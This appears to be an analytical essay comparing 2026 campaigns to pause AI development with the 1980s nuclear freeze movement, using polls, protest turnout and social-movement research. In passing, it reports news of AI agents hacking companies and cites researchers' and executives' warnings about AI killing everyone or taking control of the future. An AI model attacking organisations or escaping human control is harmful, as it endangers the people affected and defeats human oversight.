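The 1982 AP/NBC poll question also included the condition that the Soviet Union would have to stop. The AI questions don't seem to have specified whether China would slow down as well, and President Trump's main objection to a slowdown is about China. In AP-NORC's September poll, slightly under half of adults thought competing with China should be a high priority in AI policy, so his argument may not win over most people. But after Reagan's officials campaigned against the freeze, it did much worse at the ballot box than in the polls, and support for slowing AI could fall in the same way.

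People also have different reasons for wanting AI to slow down. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his biggest concern was losing his job, and that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. About as many adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Someone mainly worried about work might well prefer a different law, because a pause would delay new systems but would not stop employers from using the ones they already have.

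### How AI ranks among voters' concerns

In April 1982 a White House official warned that the freeze would probably crowd out every public issue except jobs. AI was far from that prominent in 2026. In AP-NORC's October poll, 35 percent of adults named it among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 84 percent for the cost of living, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the war with Iran.

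Even 35 percent somewhat overstates AI's importance to people, because they could name several issues. The five percentages add up to 337, so the average person named more than three of the five. When people have to choose a single issue, they choose everyday costs most often. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reports that inflation had been Americans' most important issue for four years and became even more important that October.

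In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in November, and only 6 percent chose AI or data centers. The staffers were guessing months before the alarms of September, and their answers may reflect views in Washington more than those of voters.

Still, 35 percent of American adults is more than 90 million people. Fewer than one in a hundred of them could match the size of the 1982 crowd in New York.

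AP-NORC's two polls illustrate the difference between opinion and salience. In September, about 80 percent of adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Two weeks later, fewer than half as many named AI as a major issue for their vote. So at least half of those who wanted the government to act apparently didn't plan to vote on the issue.

One reason may be that they didn't know whom to vote for. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in July which party people agreed with on AI policy, 51 percent said neither. Supporters of the freeze had an easier choice in 1984, when the Democratic platform endorsed it, although many voted for Reagan.

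Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, may matter more to some voters than AI in general. In Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Gallup's leading issues were the economy, health care and the Iran war. But the 30 percent who rated data center construction as extremely important is not far below the 47 percent who said the same about Iran. (Some of the 30 percent may have wanted more data centers, since the question asked about importance and not about sides.)

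A data center gives people a local grievance, much as the planned missile bases did in Western Europe in the early 1980s. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that the public's acceptance of AI is tested once AI has "a physical address." People who object to a data center's noise or its effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about more capable AI systems, so they could be much easier to recruit to a local campaign than to a march for a pause.

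### The groups campaigning for a pause

Until recently, most people who worried about dangerous AI tried to make it safer from inside companies and governments. In late 2025, Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quoted Social Change Lab, a research group, as saying that most advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy." The inside approach had produced results, including a US executive order on AI in 2023 and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But by then the Trump administration had cancelled the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

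PauseAI is the best established of the groups that work in public. It wants to halt development of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most things people can) until effective regulation is in place. Its British branch held its first protest in 2023. By late 2025 its American branch had an executive director, Holly Elmore, and an organizing director, Felix de Simone. De Simone described the group as a big tent for people with any concern about AI who agree with its proposals. He wanted to keep its message bipartisan because he had seen climate change become a partisan issue.

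PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. Stop AI is a separate group that opposes the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In autumn 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist who was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both groups condemned violence. The episode gave respectable organizations a reason to keep their distance, as the writer Anton Leicht had already predicted they would need to. He argued that seeking popular support would associate serious AI safety groups with people the public saw as cranks.

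Stop the AI Race holds rallies in San Francisco, where several leading AI companies have offices. It is also a partner of Irreplaceable, the newest and broadest of these groups. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions founded the group, which launched in August 2026. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), they wanted to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and get Congress to regulate AI. Their first big project was a national walkout on October 20.

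The groups' demands differ somewhat. PauseAI wants a halt until regulation is effective, and Irreplaceable wants to freeze AI so that the public and Congress can set rules. In Britain, Pull The Plug campaigns against what it calls Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI and wants regulation, but its appeal for marchers in December 2026 did not mention a pause. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement's very different groups stay united because they share the goal of limiting warming. She wondered whether people worried about AI could agree on a shared goal. Peace groups were similarly divided in 1980 until the Call gave them a single demand.

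Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, thinks a pause is an easy demand compared with climate policy, which requires people to use less energy. "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI," he said (Foot 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Most people would lose little directly, since they would keep the AI they already use. But people who hope a more capable system will find a treatment for their illness, or who have invested in AI companies, would have more to lose.

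### Partners and members

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for the October walkout, listed 18 partner organizations. A later version of Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* added four more. They fall roughly into these groups:

- **Labor:** National Nurses United, a nurses' union.
- **Climate and environment:** the Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, Climate Defenders and the Campus Climate Network.
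- **Young people and students:** Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow and Blue Future, among others.
- **Progressive and community organizing:** Public Citizen, the Women's March, UltraViolet, Make the Road States, Popular Democracy in Action and New York Communities for Change.
- **AI in particular:** Stop the AI Race, Humans in Control and Evitable.

Several of these are existing organizations of the kind that carried the freeze. But the list is narrower than the freeze's eventually became. It contains one union, although national union leaders helped to found Irreplaceable. It has no church, whereas the National Council of Churches had backed the nuclear freeze within two years of the Call. It also has no recognizably conservative group, even though most Republicans think AI is developing too fast. PauseAI is not on it either. (Irreplaceable was only about two months old at the time of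 the walkout, and the freeze had hardly any partners outside the peace movement at that age.)

Like the freeze's endorsers, an organization can add its name to a list while doing very little. A union that agrees to be a partner may email every member, give shop stewards leaflets and arrange for people to leave work together, or its president may only approve the use of its logo.

Turnout is the best evidence of what the partners did for the October walkout. In San Francisco, about two dozen protesters gathered outside OpenAI's office, where organizers from Irreplaceable and Stop the AI Race spoke. Many more people should have been there if the nurses' union and the environmental groups had seriously tried to bring out their Bay Area members. The listed partners seem to have brought almost no one to that site, but they may have put their effort into other cities, so this doesn't show that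 they did nothing nationally.

The partners also brought other causes. Protesters outside OpenAI held signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers." A year earlier, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, had warned Transformer about this kind of alliance. He expected people with a poor understanding of AI to overwhelm the specialists, and cited data centers' water use as an issue the two sides could not agree on. But a campaign that turned away people mainly worried about water or jobs would lose many of those most willing to turn out.

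### Money and paid staff

Like the early freeze campaign, the groups that want an AI pause depend heavily on people who work for little or nothing. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester who has put her degree on hold and volunteers for PauseAI. She has handed out leaflets, given talks and organized media campaigns. Pull The Plug describes its founders as a small group of ordinary people and asks supporters for donations online.

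Irreplaceable looks more like a professional organization. It launched with a national day of action and a long list of partners, and its website has a careers page. But the Emergency Peace Campaign of the 1930s showed that a large staff does not guarantee volunteers.

Opponents of an AI pause are well funded. In August 2025, a network of political action committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor AI development and oppose those who don't. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That initial funding was roughly 25 times what the nuclear freeze campaign's national office spent in its best year (about $4 million in 2026 dollars).

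The freeze had few local opponents, but campaigners for an AI pause will face well-funded ones in any election where the issue comes up. Their opponents' money probably has less effect on marches than on elections. Advertising for a candidate may persuade some voters that a pause is a bad idea, but it doesn't prevent people who already want one from marching.

### The alarms of September 2026

The pause groups got more publicity from events in early September than they had from three years of campaigning. The first came on September 3, when Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause development of advanced AI. Sanders said it was "irresponsible for society" to let AI companies make their products even more advanced.

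Warnings from inside the industry came the following week. Irreplaceable collected several of them, with dates, on its walkout page:

- **September 8:** Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then resigned from Anthropic, said neither company was "acting responsibly." He accused them of racing toward AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives."
- **September 8:** Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, said researchers "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade.
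- **September 10:** Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who had been at OpenAI for five years, said AI might kill everyone and "we need to slow down."
- **September 12:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve AI models' capabilities.
- **September 14:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named losing control of the future to AI as one of two ways AI progress could go very badly.

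In the quotation, Altman gives a warning but does not call for a slowdown. But the Associated Press reported that leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for one, to give government regulation time to catch up.

The AI researchers and executives who made these statements frightened people by agreeing with the protesters about the danger, whereas Reagan, Haig and T. K. Jones had alarmed Americans in 1981 by sounding too relaxed about nuclear war. Coxon had worked at two of the leading companies, so critics could not easily dismiss him as ignorant of the technology.

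People could question the motives of those who stayed in their jobs. Foot mentions skeptics who thought the announcements might be a marketing ploy, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies it is powerful. Miller called this suspicion "totally understandable" but said that many top scientists agreed about the risk. Coxon is much harder to suspect of marketing because he had just given up his job.

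Some of the warnings became more alarming as people passed them on. Hubinger's 10 percent estimate covered the next decade, until about 2036. Foot's article refers to a 10 percent chance of human extinction "by the end of the decade," about four years away. If both refer to the same estimate, newspaper readers got a much more urgent version.

Politicians responded quickly. On September 9 Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, urged people to read one of the warnings and said AI companies were in a "blind race." On September 15 Louise Haigh, the deputy to Britain's prime minister, told a trade union conference that the government needed to heed the warnings of people at the forefront of AI. Trump argued against slowing down.

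Foot reported on September 18 that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK in recent days, after Coxon's warning and news stories about AI agents hacking companies. Miller said the group had grown fairly steadily for three years and "then suddenly last week it has all completely changed." He runs the campaign and had reason to talk up its growth, but even 20,000 sign-ups in under two weeks would be a very large increase for a group that started with two people.

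The national polls are less useful for measuring this effect. AP-NORC and Quinnipiac both interviewed people two to three weeks after Coxon's statement, so their results may reflect a brief rise in concern or what people already thought. Only polls that asked the same questions before September could show how much of the concern was new.

### Protests before September

From 2023 to 2025, protests for an AI pause were usually tiny. Alistair Stewart organized PauseAI UK's first protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, and Miller was the only other person who came. The next year Elmore said on a podcast that PauseAI US's protests were often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting." In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence. One of them, Michael Trazzi,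 spent a week outside DeepMind's office. A small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and he thought a company would respond only to people who came every day and were "actually being annoying."

Elmore's explanation is somewhat persuasive for that period, when most supporters were specialists. People who work in AI safety may think research or a government job is a better use of their time than protesting, and may not want future employers to see them at a protest. But this explains little about the nurses, truck drivers and students who began to worry about AI later. Most of the public has never studied AI safety and is not obviously less willing to protest about AI than about other issues.

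### San Francisco and the October walkout

San Francisco had already had a march in March 2026. On September 17, nine days after Coxon's statement, Stop the AI Race rallied there outside Dreamforce, a large annual technology conference. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters. Nine days is little time to organize a rally, and this one was on a Thursday morning.

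Irreplaceable had more time to prepare for October 20, and much more help. Two days earlier, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that local students would take part. KQED reported rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses, including in Los Angeles, New York and Florida. It again counted about two dozen people at the rally outside OpenAI.

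The number of sites, 50, gives almost no indication of how many people took part. Irreplaceable's web page invited anyone to host a walkout, so a site could have had a large crowd or only a few people. As an illustration, if every site had drawn as many people as the one in San Francisco, national turnout would have been about 1,200. Campuses may well have drawn more, since missing a lecture is easier than leaving a job, while smaller towns may have drawn fewer. To match the crowd in New York in 1982, the 50 sites would have needed an average of 15,000 people each.

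A walkout also happens during the working day, when many supporters would lose pay or annoy their manager by leaving. Low turnout on a Tuesday is therefore weaker evidence of low demand than it would be on a Saturday, the day of the week when the 1982 New York rally was held.

### London and Stockholm

The largest crowd was in London, where PauseAI rallied on November 21 for a formal moratorium on advanced AI. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts the crowd at around 1,000, though other reports put it only in the hundreds. Even a few hundred would be far more than the two people who turned out in 2023.

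Two weeks later, hundreds of people joined the March Against the Machines from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, carrying giant effigies of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, names Pull The Plug as the organizer, and Mills adds the environmental group Extinction Rebellion. In Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the organizers complained about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, and called for more democratic oversight rather than a pause. The sign-up form let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Some marchers probably wanted a pause too, but the march's total turnout is not a count of people who support one.

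A protest in Stockholm on the same day does belong in that total. Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026) reports that several hundred people joined a demonstration by PauseAI's Swedish branch in Medborgarplatsen, a central square. They wanted a pause in developing the most advanced AI systems.

| Protest (2026) | Day | Time since Coxon's statement | Main demand | People |
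| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco, September 17 | Thursday | 9 days | Stop the AI race | About 24 |
| San Francisco, October 20 | Tuesday | 6 weeks | Freeze AI development | About 24 |
| London, November 21 | Saturday | 10 weeks | Moratorium on advanced AI | Hundreds to about 1,000 |
| London, December 5 | Saturday | 12 weeks | Oversight and regulation | Hundreds |
| Stockholm, December 5 | Saturday | 12 weeks | Pause the most advanced AI | Several hundred |

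The three larger protests all took place in Europe, on Saturdays, at least ten weeks after the alarms. Any of those differences could explain why they drew more people than the San Francisco protests. The organizers had more time, supporters were free to come, and PauseAI UK had a long list of new names to invite. Public worry about AI could also have kept growing through the autumn, though the October polls don't show whether it did.

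The London rally also gives a rough measure of how many people act when asked. If 20,000 people had signed up with PauseAI by mid-September and 1,000 came to the November rally, about one person came for every 20 who had signed up. If 50,000 had signed up, it would be one for every 50, or one for every 100 if the crowd was 500. The real rate among people on the list was probably lower, because some of the crowd would have come with friends or heard about the rally elsewhere. People who sign up in a week of frightening news are also much keener than the average person who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast. On the other hand, many of those who signed up may live hours from London.

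Even London's 1,000 people were only about 0.0015 percent of the UK population, while the 1982 New York crowd was about 0.3 percent of the US population. A British march on the same scale would need more than 200,000 people. Stockholm probably drew a slightly larger share of its country's population than London did, because Sweden has fewer than 11 million people and about 160 would have matched London's share.

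## What the freeze's speed does and does not show about AI pause activism

About 600 activists heard Forsberg propose a nuclear freeze in December 1979, and thirty months later about 750,000 people marched in New York. The November rally in London may have drawn more people than heard Forsberg's proposal. Campaigners for an AI pause find the freeze's growth encouraging, and in the autumn of 2026 writers began to argue about whether they should.

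### The 2026 argument over the comparison

Lovely is the most optimistic. Stopping the AI companies, he writes, "doesn't require us to reinvent the wheel." His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The freeze started small, with a demand that was simple, ambitious and binding on both superpowers.
2. Activists deliberately took it to people outside the peace movement. Reagan's militarism also brought together some unlikely allies, including radical pacifists, retired admirals, labor unions and people who wanted a balanced budget.
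3. Just over two years later, this coalition held what was then the country's largest protest.
4. People who want to stop the AI companies should therefore organize in the same way.

The last step works only if AI activists now lack what peace activists lacked in 1979. If peace activists lacked only a good demand and a plan for spreading it, AI activists can copy the solution. But Lovely also attributes the freeze's rise to Reagan frightening people, which activists can't arrange.

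On November 30, Semafor reported on a new campaign by a group that wants to freeze AI development. The next day, Rothman (2026) wrote in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that AI's "most dogmatic opponents" had settled on the nuclear freeze as their historical model. He revived Krauthammer's charge of "strategic vacuity," which implies that because the freeze was an empty idea and the AI campaigners are copying it, their idea is empty too.

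Even if Rothman is right that the idea is empty, it could still be very popular. His argument is about whether people should want a pause, so it doesn't help to explain how many would march for one. The same is true of the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which argued in August that the AI safety movement's proposals "cannot meaningfully reduce" the risks.

Another objection is that if AI were so dangerous, millions of people would be in the streets. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay by someone who wants a pause to become politically plausible, takes this objection seriously. The objection assumes that people who badly want something will march for it, so very few people must badly want an AI pause, because very few march for one. The freeze seems to strengthen this objection, since it took off while its national office was spending about $40,000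 a year.

Activists reject the assumption that the public still needs persuading. De Simone told Transformer that a pause was "broadly popular with the US public" and that PauseAI's job was to turn that support into action. Trazzi, the hunger striker, thought much of the public was already convinced and mainly needed to hear that it had a voice.

### Sympathizers who stay home

Klandermans and Oegema studied this problem with a survey in a Dutch town in 1983, when peace groups were organizing a demonstration in The Hague against the planned American cruise missiles. About 550,000 people went, nearly 4 percent of the Dutch population, making it the largest demonstration in Dutch history. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join movements, reports that 74 percent of the survey's respondents opposed the missiles and 4 percent took part in the demonstration, or about one opponent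 in 18.

In the AP/NBC poll of April 1982, 74 percent of Americans supported a verifiable freeze. That was about 120 million adults, roughly one in 165 of whom marched in New York. In the Netherlands, where the level of support happened to be the same, the turnout rate was nine times higher. Short distances and the missiles due to arrive there probably explain some of the gap, as with the Amsterdam march of 1981. Still, the comparison shows that majority support in a poll and the size of a crowd are poor guides to each other.

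Besides contact with the peace movement and a free day, a sympathizer needed acquaintances who were also going to the demonstration. The sympathizer also had to believe that it would push the Dutch government to work against the arms race, even if it didn't stop the missiles.

Only sympathizers whom the movement reached could go, so at least one in 18 of those it reached must have gone. If it had reached only half of all sympathizers, the rate would have been one in nine. But contact from a peace organization mattered less to people's intentions than contact with friends, relatives and neighbors, which is harder to buy.

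Even people who plan to act often don't. Oegema and Klandermans later followed people who said they would sign a petition against the missiles. Within several months, 18.2 percent had changed their minds, and 14.8 percent of the rest never signed. Only about 70 percent of the original group signed, although signing is much easier than traveling to a march. The dropouts tended to be less committed and to have less support around them or less contact with other signers.

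The 1979 Three Mile Island accident provides better evidence about sympathizers whom nobody has asked to take part. Local residents formed a group to keep the plant closed and monitor the cleanup. Of the residents who agreed with those aims, 13 percent took part in the group's activities. Researchers asked the other 87 percent why they hadn't.

| Main reasons for not taking part | Share of absent sympathizers |
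| --- | --- |
| Had not heard of the group | 26% |
| Family and personal preoccupations | 18% |
| Opposed to joining any group | 9% |
| Never received an invitation | 8% |
| Economic pressures | 7% |
| Disagreed with the group's tactics | 6% |
| Felt politically powerless | 5% |
| Thought others could do the work | 5% |
| Did not think the problem was serious | 4% |

The group had failed to reach 30 percent of its sympathizers, or about a third of those who didn't take part. If it had reached them and they had joined at the same rate as everyone else, participation would have risen from 13 percent to about 18 percent. That would have been a useful gain, but most sympathizers would still not have participated. Some of those who had never heard of the group may also have been paying little attention to the issue, which would partly reflect low demand.

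This was a local group in a place where everyone knew about the accident. Campaigners for an AI pause have probably reached a far smaller share of their sympathizers, so recruiting could help them much more.

### The same arithmetic for an AI march

Suppose that 100 million American adults would support an AI pause. This is a guess, since the main polls of autumn 2026 had no direct question about one. Turnout at a national day of marches would then depend on how many of these supporters are invited by organizers, and how many of those invited come.

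| Supporters asked | 1 in 1,000 turns up | 1 in 100 turns up | 1 in 20 turns up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 (0.1%) | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 million (1%) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 million (10%) | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

The October walkout would have drawn about 1,200 people nationally if San Francisco was typical. In the table, organizers could have drawn 1,000 by asking 100,000 people and persuading one in 100, or by asking a million and persuading one in 1,000. If they then asked 10 million people and the rates held, they would get 100,000 marchers in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

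Matching the New York crowd of 1982 would take about 10 million invitations, with one in 13 accepted. But at the freeze's turnout rate of one supporter in 165, 100 million supporters would produce about 600,000 marchers.

Organizers could measure quite cheaply how much an invitation raises turnout. Before a march, they could phone a random half of a mailing list and then compare how many people from each half came. People on a mailing list are keener than the average supporter, so the result would overstate the effect for the country as a whole. But a call from a stranger probably persuades fewer people than an invitation from a friend.

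Organizers also have to find their supporters, and polls don't identify them individually. Klandermans (2022), in *Consensus and Action Mobilization*, points out that finding supporters is easy when they live in one neighborhood or work for one company, but often hard otherwise. Opponents of a data center, for example, can canvass the homes nearest to it. In New England, the freeze campaign could use town meetings, which supporters were already attending for other business.

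### What each explanation predicts

A single small march fits both explanations, but they predict different things over time.

| Evidence | Prediction if demand is the limit | Prediction if organizing is the limit | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peace groups, 1976–1979 | Experienced groups still draw small crowds | Experienced groups draw large crowds | Small crowds against nuclear weapons |
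| Timing of the freeze's money | Growth, then donations | Donations, then growth | Mostly growth first |
| The freeze after June 1982 | Crowds shrink as fear fades | Crowds hold up while budgets grow | Crowds shrank while budgets grew |
| Who joined the freeze | The most worried people | People with ties to the organizers | A mostly white movement, though Black students were more worried |
| AI protests after September 2026 | Crowds grow quickly wherever the alarms are heard | Crowds grow where organizers have names and time | About 24 people in San Francisco, hundreds in London and Stockholm |

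The freeze's forerunners, funding and decline are evidence that public demand mainly drove its rise, while its racial makeup is evidence for organizing. There are good objections to each. The forerunners of the late 1970s also lacked Forsberg's proposal, so its wording may have made some of the difference. The salaries AFSC paid were an investment in organizing, even though they never appeared in the national campaign's budget. And nobody organized a second national rally when the campaign had the most money, so a lack of organizing may have contributed to the decline.

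The freeze's history suggests that organizations and money could not produce a mass movement against nuclear weapons until people became worried enough. It is not evidence of how worried people are about AI, so someone could accept everything in the table about the freeze and still think that AI pause activism mainly lacks organizers.

The freeze's speed does suggest that a campaign can grow quickly on little money once many people are frightened and have a demand they can support. If fear of AI rose sharply in September 2026, pause groups should therefore have been able to grow quickly without big donors. The tens of thousands of people who signed up with PauseAI UK fit that expectation very well. But only two dozen people protested outside OpenAI six weeks after the alarms, which does not fit it, particularly since Irreplaceable had a long list of partners by then.

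The European protests were on Saturdays and their organizers had more time, and PauseAI UK also had new names to contact. These advantages somewhat favor the organizing explanation, but many of the names came in because of the alarms. London's success was therefore partly due to higher demand, which organizers had ten weeks to use.

### When the AI clock should start

Irreplaceable launched in August 2026 and is about four months old. It is well ahead of where the freeze was four months after the Call came out, when the freeze had one local ballot drive and no national organization.

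But PauseAI UK was already protesting in 2023. Measured from then, AI pause activism is far behind the freeze campaign. By the spring of 1983, three years after the Call, the New York rally had already taken place and the House was about to pass a freeze resolution.

The longer timeline is fairer because it starts from a public demand in both cases. A defender of the AI campaigns could reply that PauseAI is more like NOMOR, the Chicago group with the one-sided demand. In that case Irreplaceable would be the equivalent of the freeze, and the mass movement would have only just begun. This may be right, but anyone can excuse a slow movement by calling its first years preparation, and no one can check that until the movement grows or fades.

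Counting from the alarms gives a better test. Reagan talked about limited nuclear war in October 1981. By the end of the year, local freeze groups were forming faster than Kehler's staff could list them. The Vermont votes came about five months after Reagan's remark, and the New York rally about eight months after. Jacob Coxon's public warning came on September 8, 2026, so an AI movement on the same timetable would have new local groups by December and its biggest rally around May 2027.

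It is therefore reasonable to look for local groups by early December, but too soon to expect a crowd like New York's. Freeze activists had also been organizing locally for about 18 months when Reagan made his remark. PauseAI has been campaigning for longer than that, but its small protests outside company offices probably produced fewer local volunteers than the freeze's ballot drives and town meetings did.

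### How the causes differ

Freeze campaigners could point to Hiroshima, while the worst harms AI campaigners warn about are forecasts. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, calls it a "misleadingly simple analogy" to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and suggests nuclear winter as a closer match. If harm from AI arrives gradually, people may have no single event to picture, which probably makes them harder to mobilize.

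Nuclear power may be the better comparison. Capelouto (2026), in *Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented*, uses old newspapers to draw parallels between the debates over nuclear power and AI, but also finds limits to the analogy. Private companies sold nuclear power as a useful product, as they do AI. The big 1979 rally against nuclear power followed an accident that led more than 150,000 people to evacuate temporarily. AI agents' attacks on companies made alarming news in 2026 but did not force whole towns to evacuate.

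People also use AI every day, which was not true of nuclear weapons in 1982. In June 2025, a researcher at Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it." That was 15 months before the alarms, and by September 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Still, people probably find it difficult to stay frightened of something that regularly helps them.

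Private AI companies may be a less useful target for activists than Reagan was. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, distinguishes anger, which moves people to protest, from fear, which can make them hold back. Reagan's officials made people afraid of nuclear war and angry at the government. It is harder to be angry with an AI executive who agrees that companies should slow down.

Executives' warnings could even calm some people, if those people conclude that the companies are handling the problem. That would fit Meyer's explanation of why protest waves end. In *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future tries to keep people angry at the companies without dismissing the threat. The marchers who carried effigies of Musk and Zuckerberg through London were evidently angry at technology bosses, but the march's organizers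 were not asking for a pause.

Political conditions look more favorable than they used to. *Efficacy of AI activism*, an online discussion of whether protests against AI could work, cited the shortage of elite allies for a pause as a key reason for pessimism. By April 2026, according to vanden Heuvel (2026), Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were calling for a halt to data center expansion. In September, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill for a pause. Meyer's theory predicts that such divisions among political elites help protest to spread. But the pause still has much less support in Congress than the freeze had, since the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution had a leading senator from each party and 139 supporters on the day it appeared.

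Freeze supporters could also answer people who worried that the Soviet Union would race ahead, because the Soviets would have to stop too. Irreplaceable's slogan, "Freeze AI Now," doesn't address the same worry about China. Sanders has come closer to an answer. In April, Common Dreams reports, he brought American and Chinese AI experts together at the Capitol and called for common safety standards and progress toward a treaty to prevent uncontrollable superintelligence.

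Campaigners could easily add China to a slogan, though getting its government to agree would be much harder. Forsberg did not have Soviet agreement either when she published the Call. Of all the differences, this is the easiest for campaigners to address, and the polls on the freeze suggest it could matter a great deal.

### When demand and organizing raise each other's effect

The smallest march in the table of possible AI marches has 100 people. It would grow to 1,000 if organizers asked ten times as many supporters to come or if supporters were ten times as likely to come, and to 10,000 if both happened.

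That is 9,900 extra marchers. More asking alone would have brought 900 of them, and more willingness alone another 900. The other 8,100 come only because both increased. Between 1979 and 1982, Americans became more worried, and activists also asked many more of them to act. So it may be impossible to say how much of the New York crowd was due to fear and how much to organizing, even with perfect records.

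The two can also reinforce each other. Klandermans explains that people who expect a small turnout have little reason to come, since a tiny protest is unlikely to change anything, and when they stay home the turnout is small. This could work against AI pause groups for some time. Anyone who saw pictures of two dozen people outside OpenAI in October could reasonably have decided to skip the next protest. In 1982 the Vermont votes had the opposite effect, because they showed people across the country that the freeze could win.

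van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013), in *The social psychology of protest*, report that people who believe protest works are more likely to take part, a link that holds up across many studies. They separate two beliefs, that a group can unite to solve a problem and that the political system will respond. A supporter of a pause who thinks the companies will ignore any march counts as low demand, since they won't act. But a campaign that won something small, such as a city council resolution, might change their mind without making them any more worried about AI.

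This is a reason to spend money on a few events that are likely to succeed before attempting a national one.

Klandermans writes that recruiting through existing organizations is easier than building a new network but riskier, since a partner may use the campaign for its own ends or refuse to cooperate. *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously* argues that the AI safety movement underrates the organized left as a partner. Unions and progressive groups could reach many people whom PauseAI can't.

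But recruiting through the left could lose supporters on the right. According to a summary of research on a Dutch campaign against cruise missiles, in the grants database Grantome, public support for an initially popular issue can fall as the issue becomes politicized. Millions of people sent postcards to the government in that campaign, but the government still approved the missiles. In September 2026, a majority of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and some of them might change their minds if a pause came to look like a left-wing cause. The freeze's supporters took care to avoid this, with some success, by recruiting churches and town meetings as well as unions.

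### What one success can prove

Hardly anyone would compare AI pause activism with the freeze if the freeze had stalled in 1981. Even if only one popular cause in 50 took off this way, the freeze would look the same to someone reading about it in 2026, but copying its methods would usually fail.

Meyer advises organizers to try far more often than they expect to succeed, since they can't know which moment will bring people out. He means this as encouragement, but it also implies that most attempts fail.

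Other campaigns have moved at different speeds. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK has been thinking about the British campaign against slavery, which he says changed the public's mind very quickly. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, 20 years after campaigners formed their main committee, and abolishing slavery itself took about three more decades. By that standard, PauseAI's first three years are no cause for concern. But a supporter who thinks dangerous AI is only a few years away would need PauseAI to succeed much sooner.

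One case can still disprove a general rule, and the freeze shows that a campaign can draw a huge crowd without a large national budget, and that a movement with small protests one year can have enormous ones soon afterwards. Dismissing an AI pause only because its marches are small in 2026 relies on reasoning that would have been wrong about the freeze in 1979. But the freeze can't show that a popular demand and good organizing are enough, because Reagan's presidency also helped its organizers.

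A fairer test would include popular causes that did not produce mass protests, such as opposition to the war with Iran, which took place in the same year as the AI marches.

### Whether people still march

*Where Are the Mass Protests Against the Iran War?* (Berrigan, 2026) reports that the war was deeply unpopular in the United States but that no mass movement against it had appeared by October 2026. That month, 64 percent of adults named the war among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 35 percent for AI. The country also has peace groups much older than PauseAI. So a cause that more people considered important, with more experienced organizations, had not drawn crowds like those of 1982 either.

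Berrigan, a longtime peace activist, thinks older activists may be looking for resistance in the wrong places because they expect marches. Her editor, Nick Turse, writes in his introduction that the people who protested against the wars after September 11, 2001, did not stop them and gained no influence by being right. Someone who remembers that may oppose the Iran war strongly and still see no point in marching.

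If this is a general problem, small AI marches are weaker evidence of low demand than they would have been in 1982. But the nationwide "No Kings" rallies against Trump in June and October 2025 each drew millions of Americans. Klandermans's figures don't show a long decline in Europe either. The share of British people who had taken part in a demonstration rose from 9 percent in 1974 to 25 percent in 1990. Between 2002 and 2010, a steady 6 to 7 percent of people in 16 European countries said they had joined a lawful demonstration in the past year.

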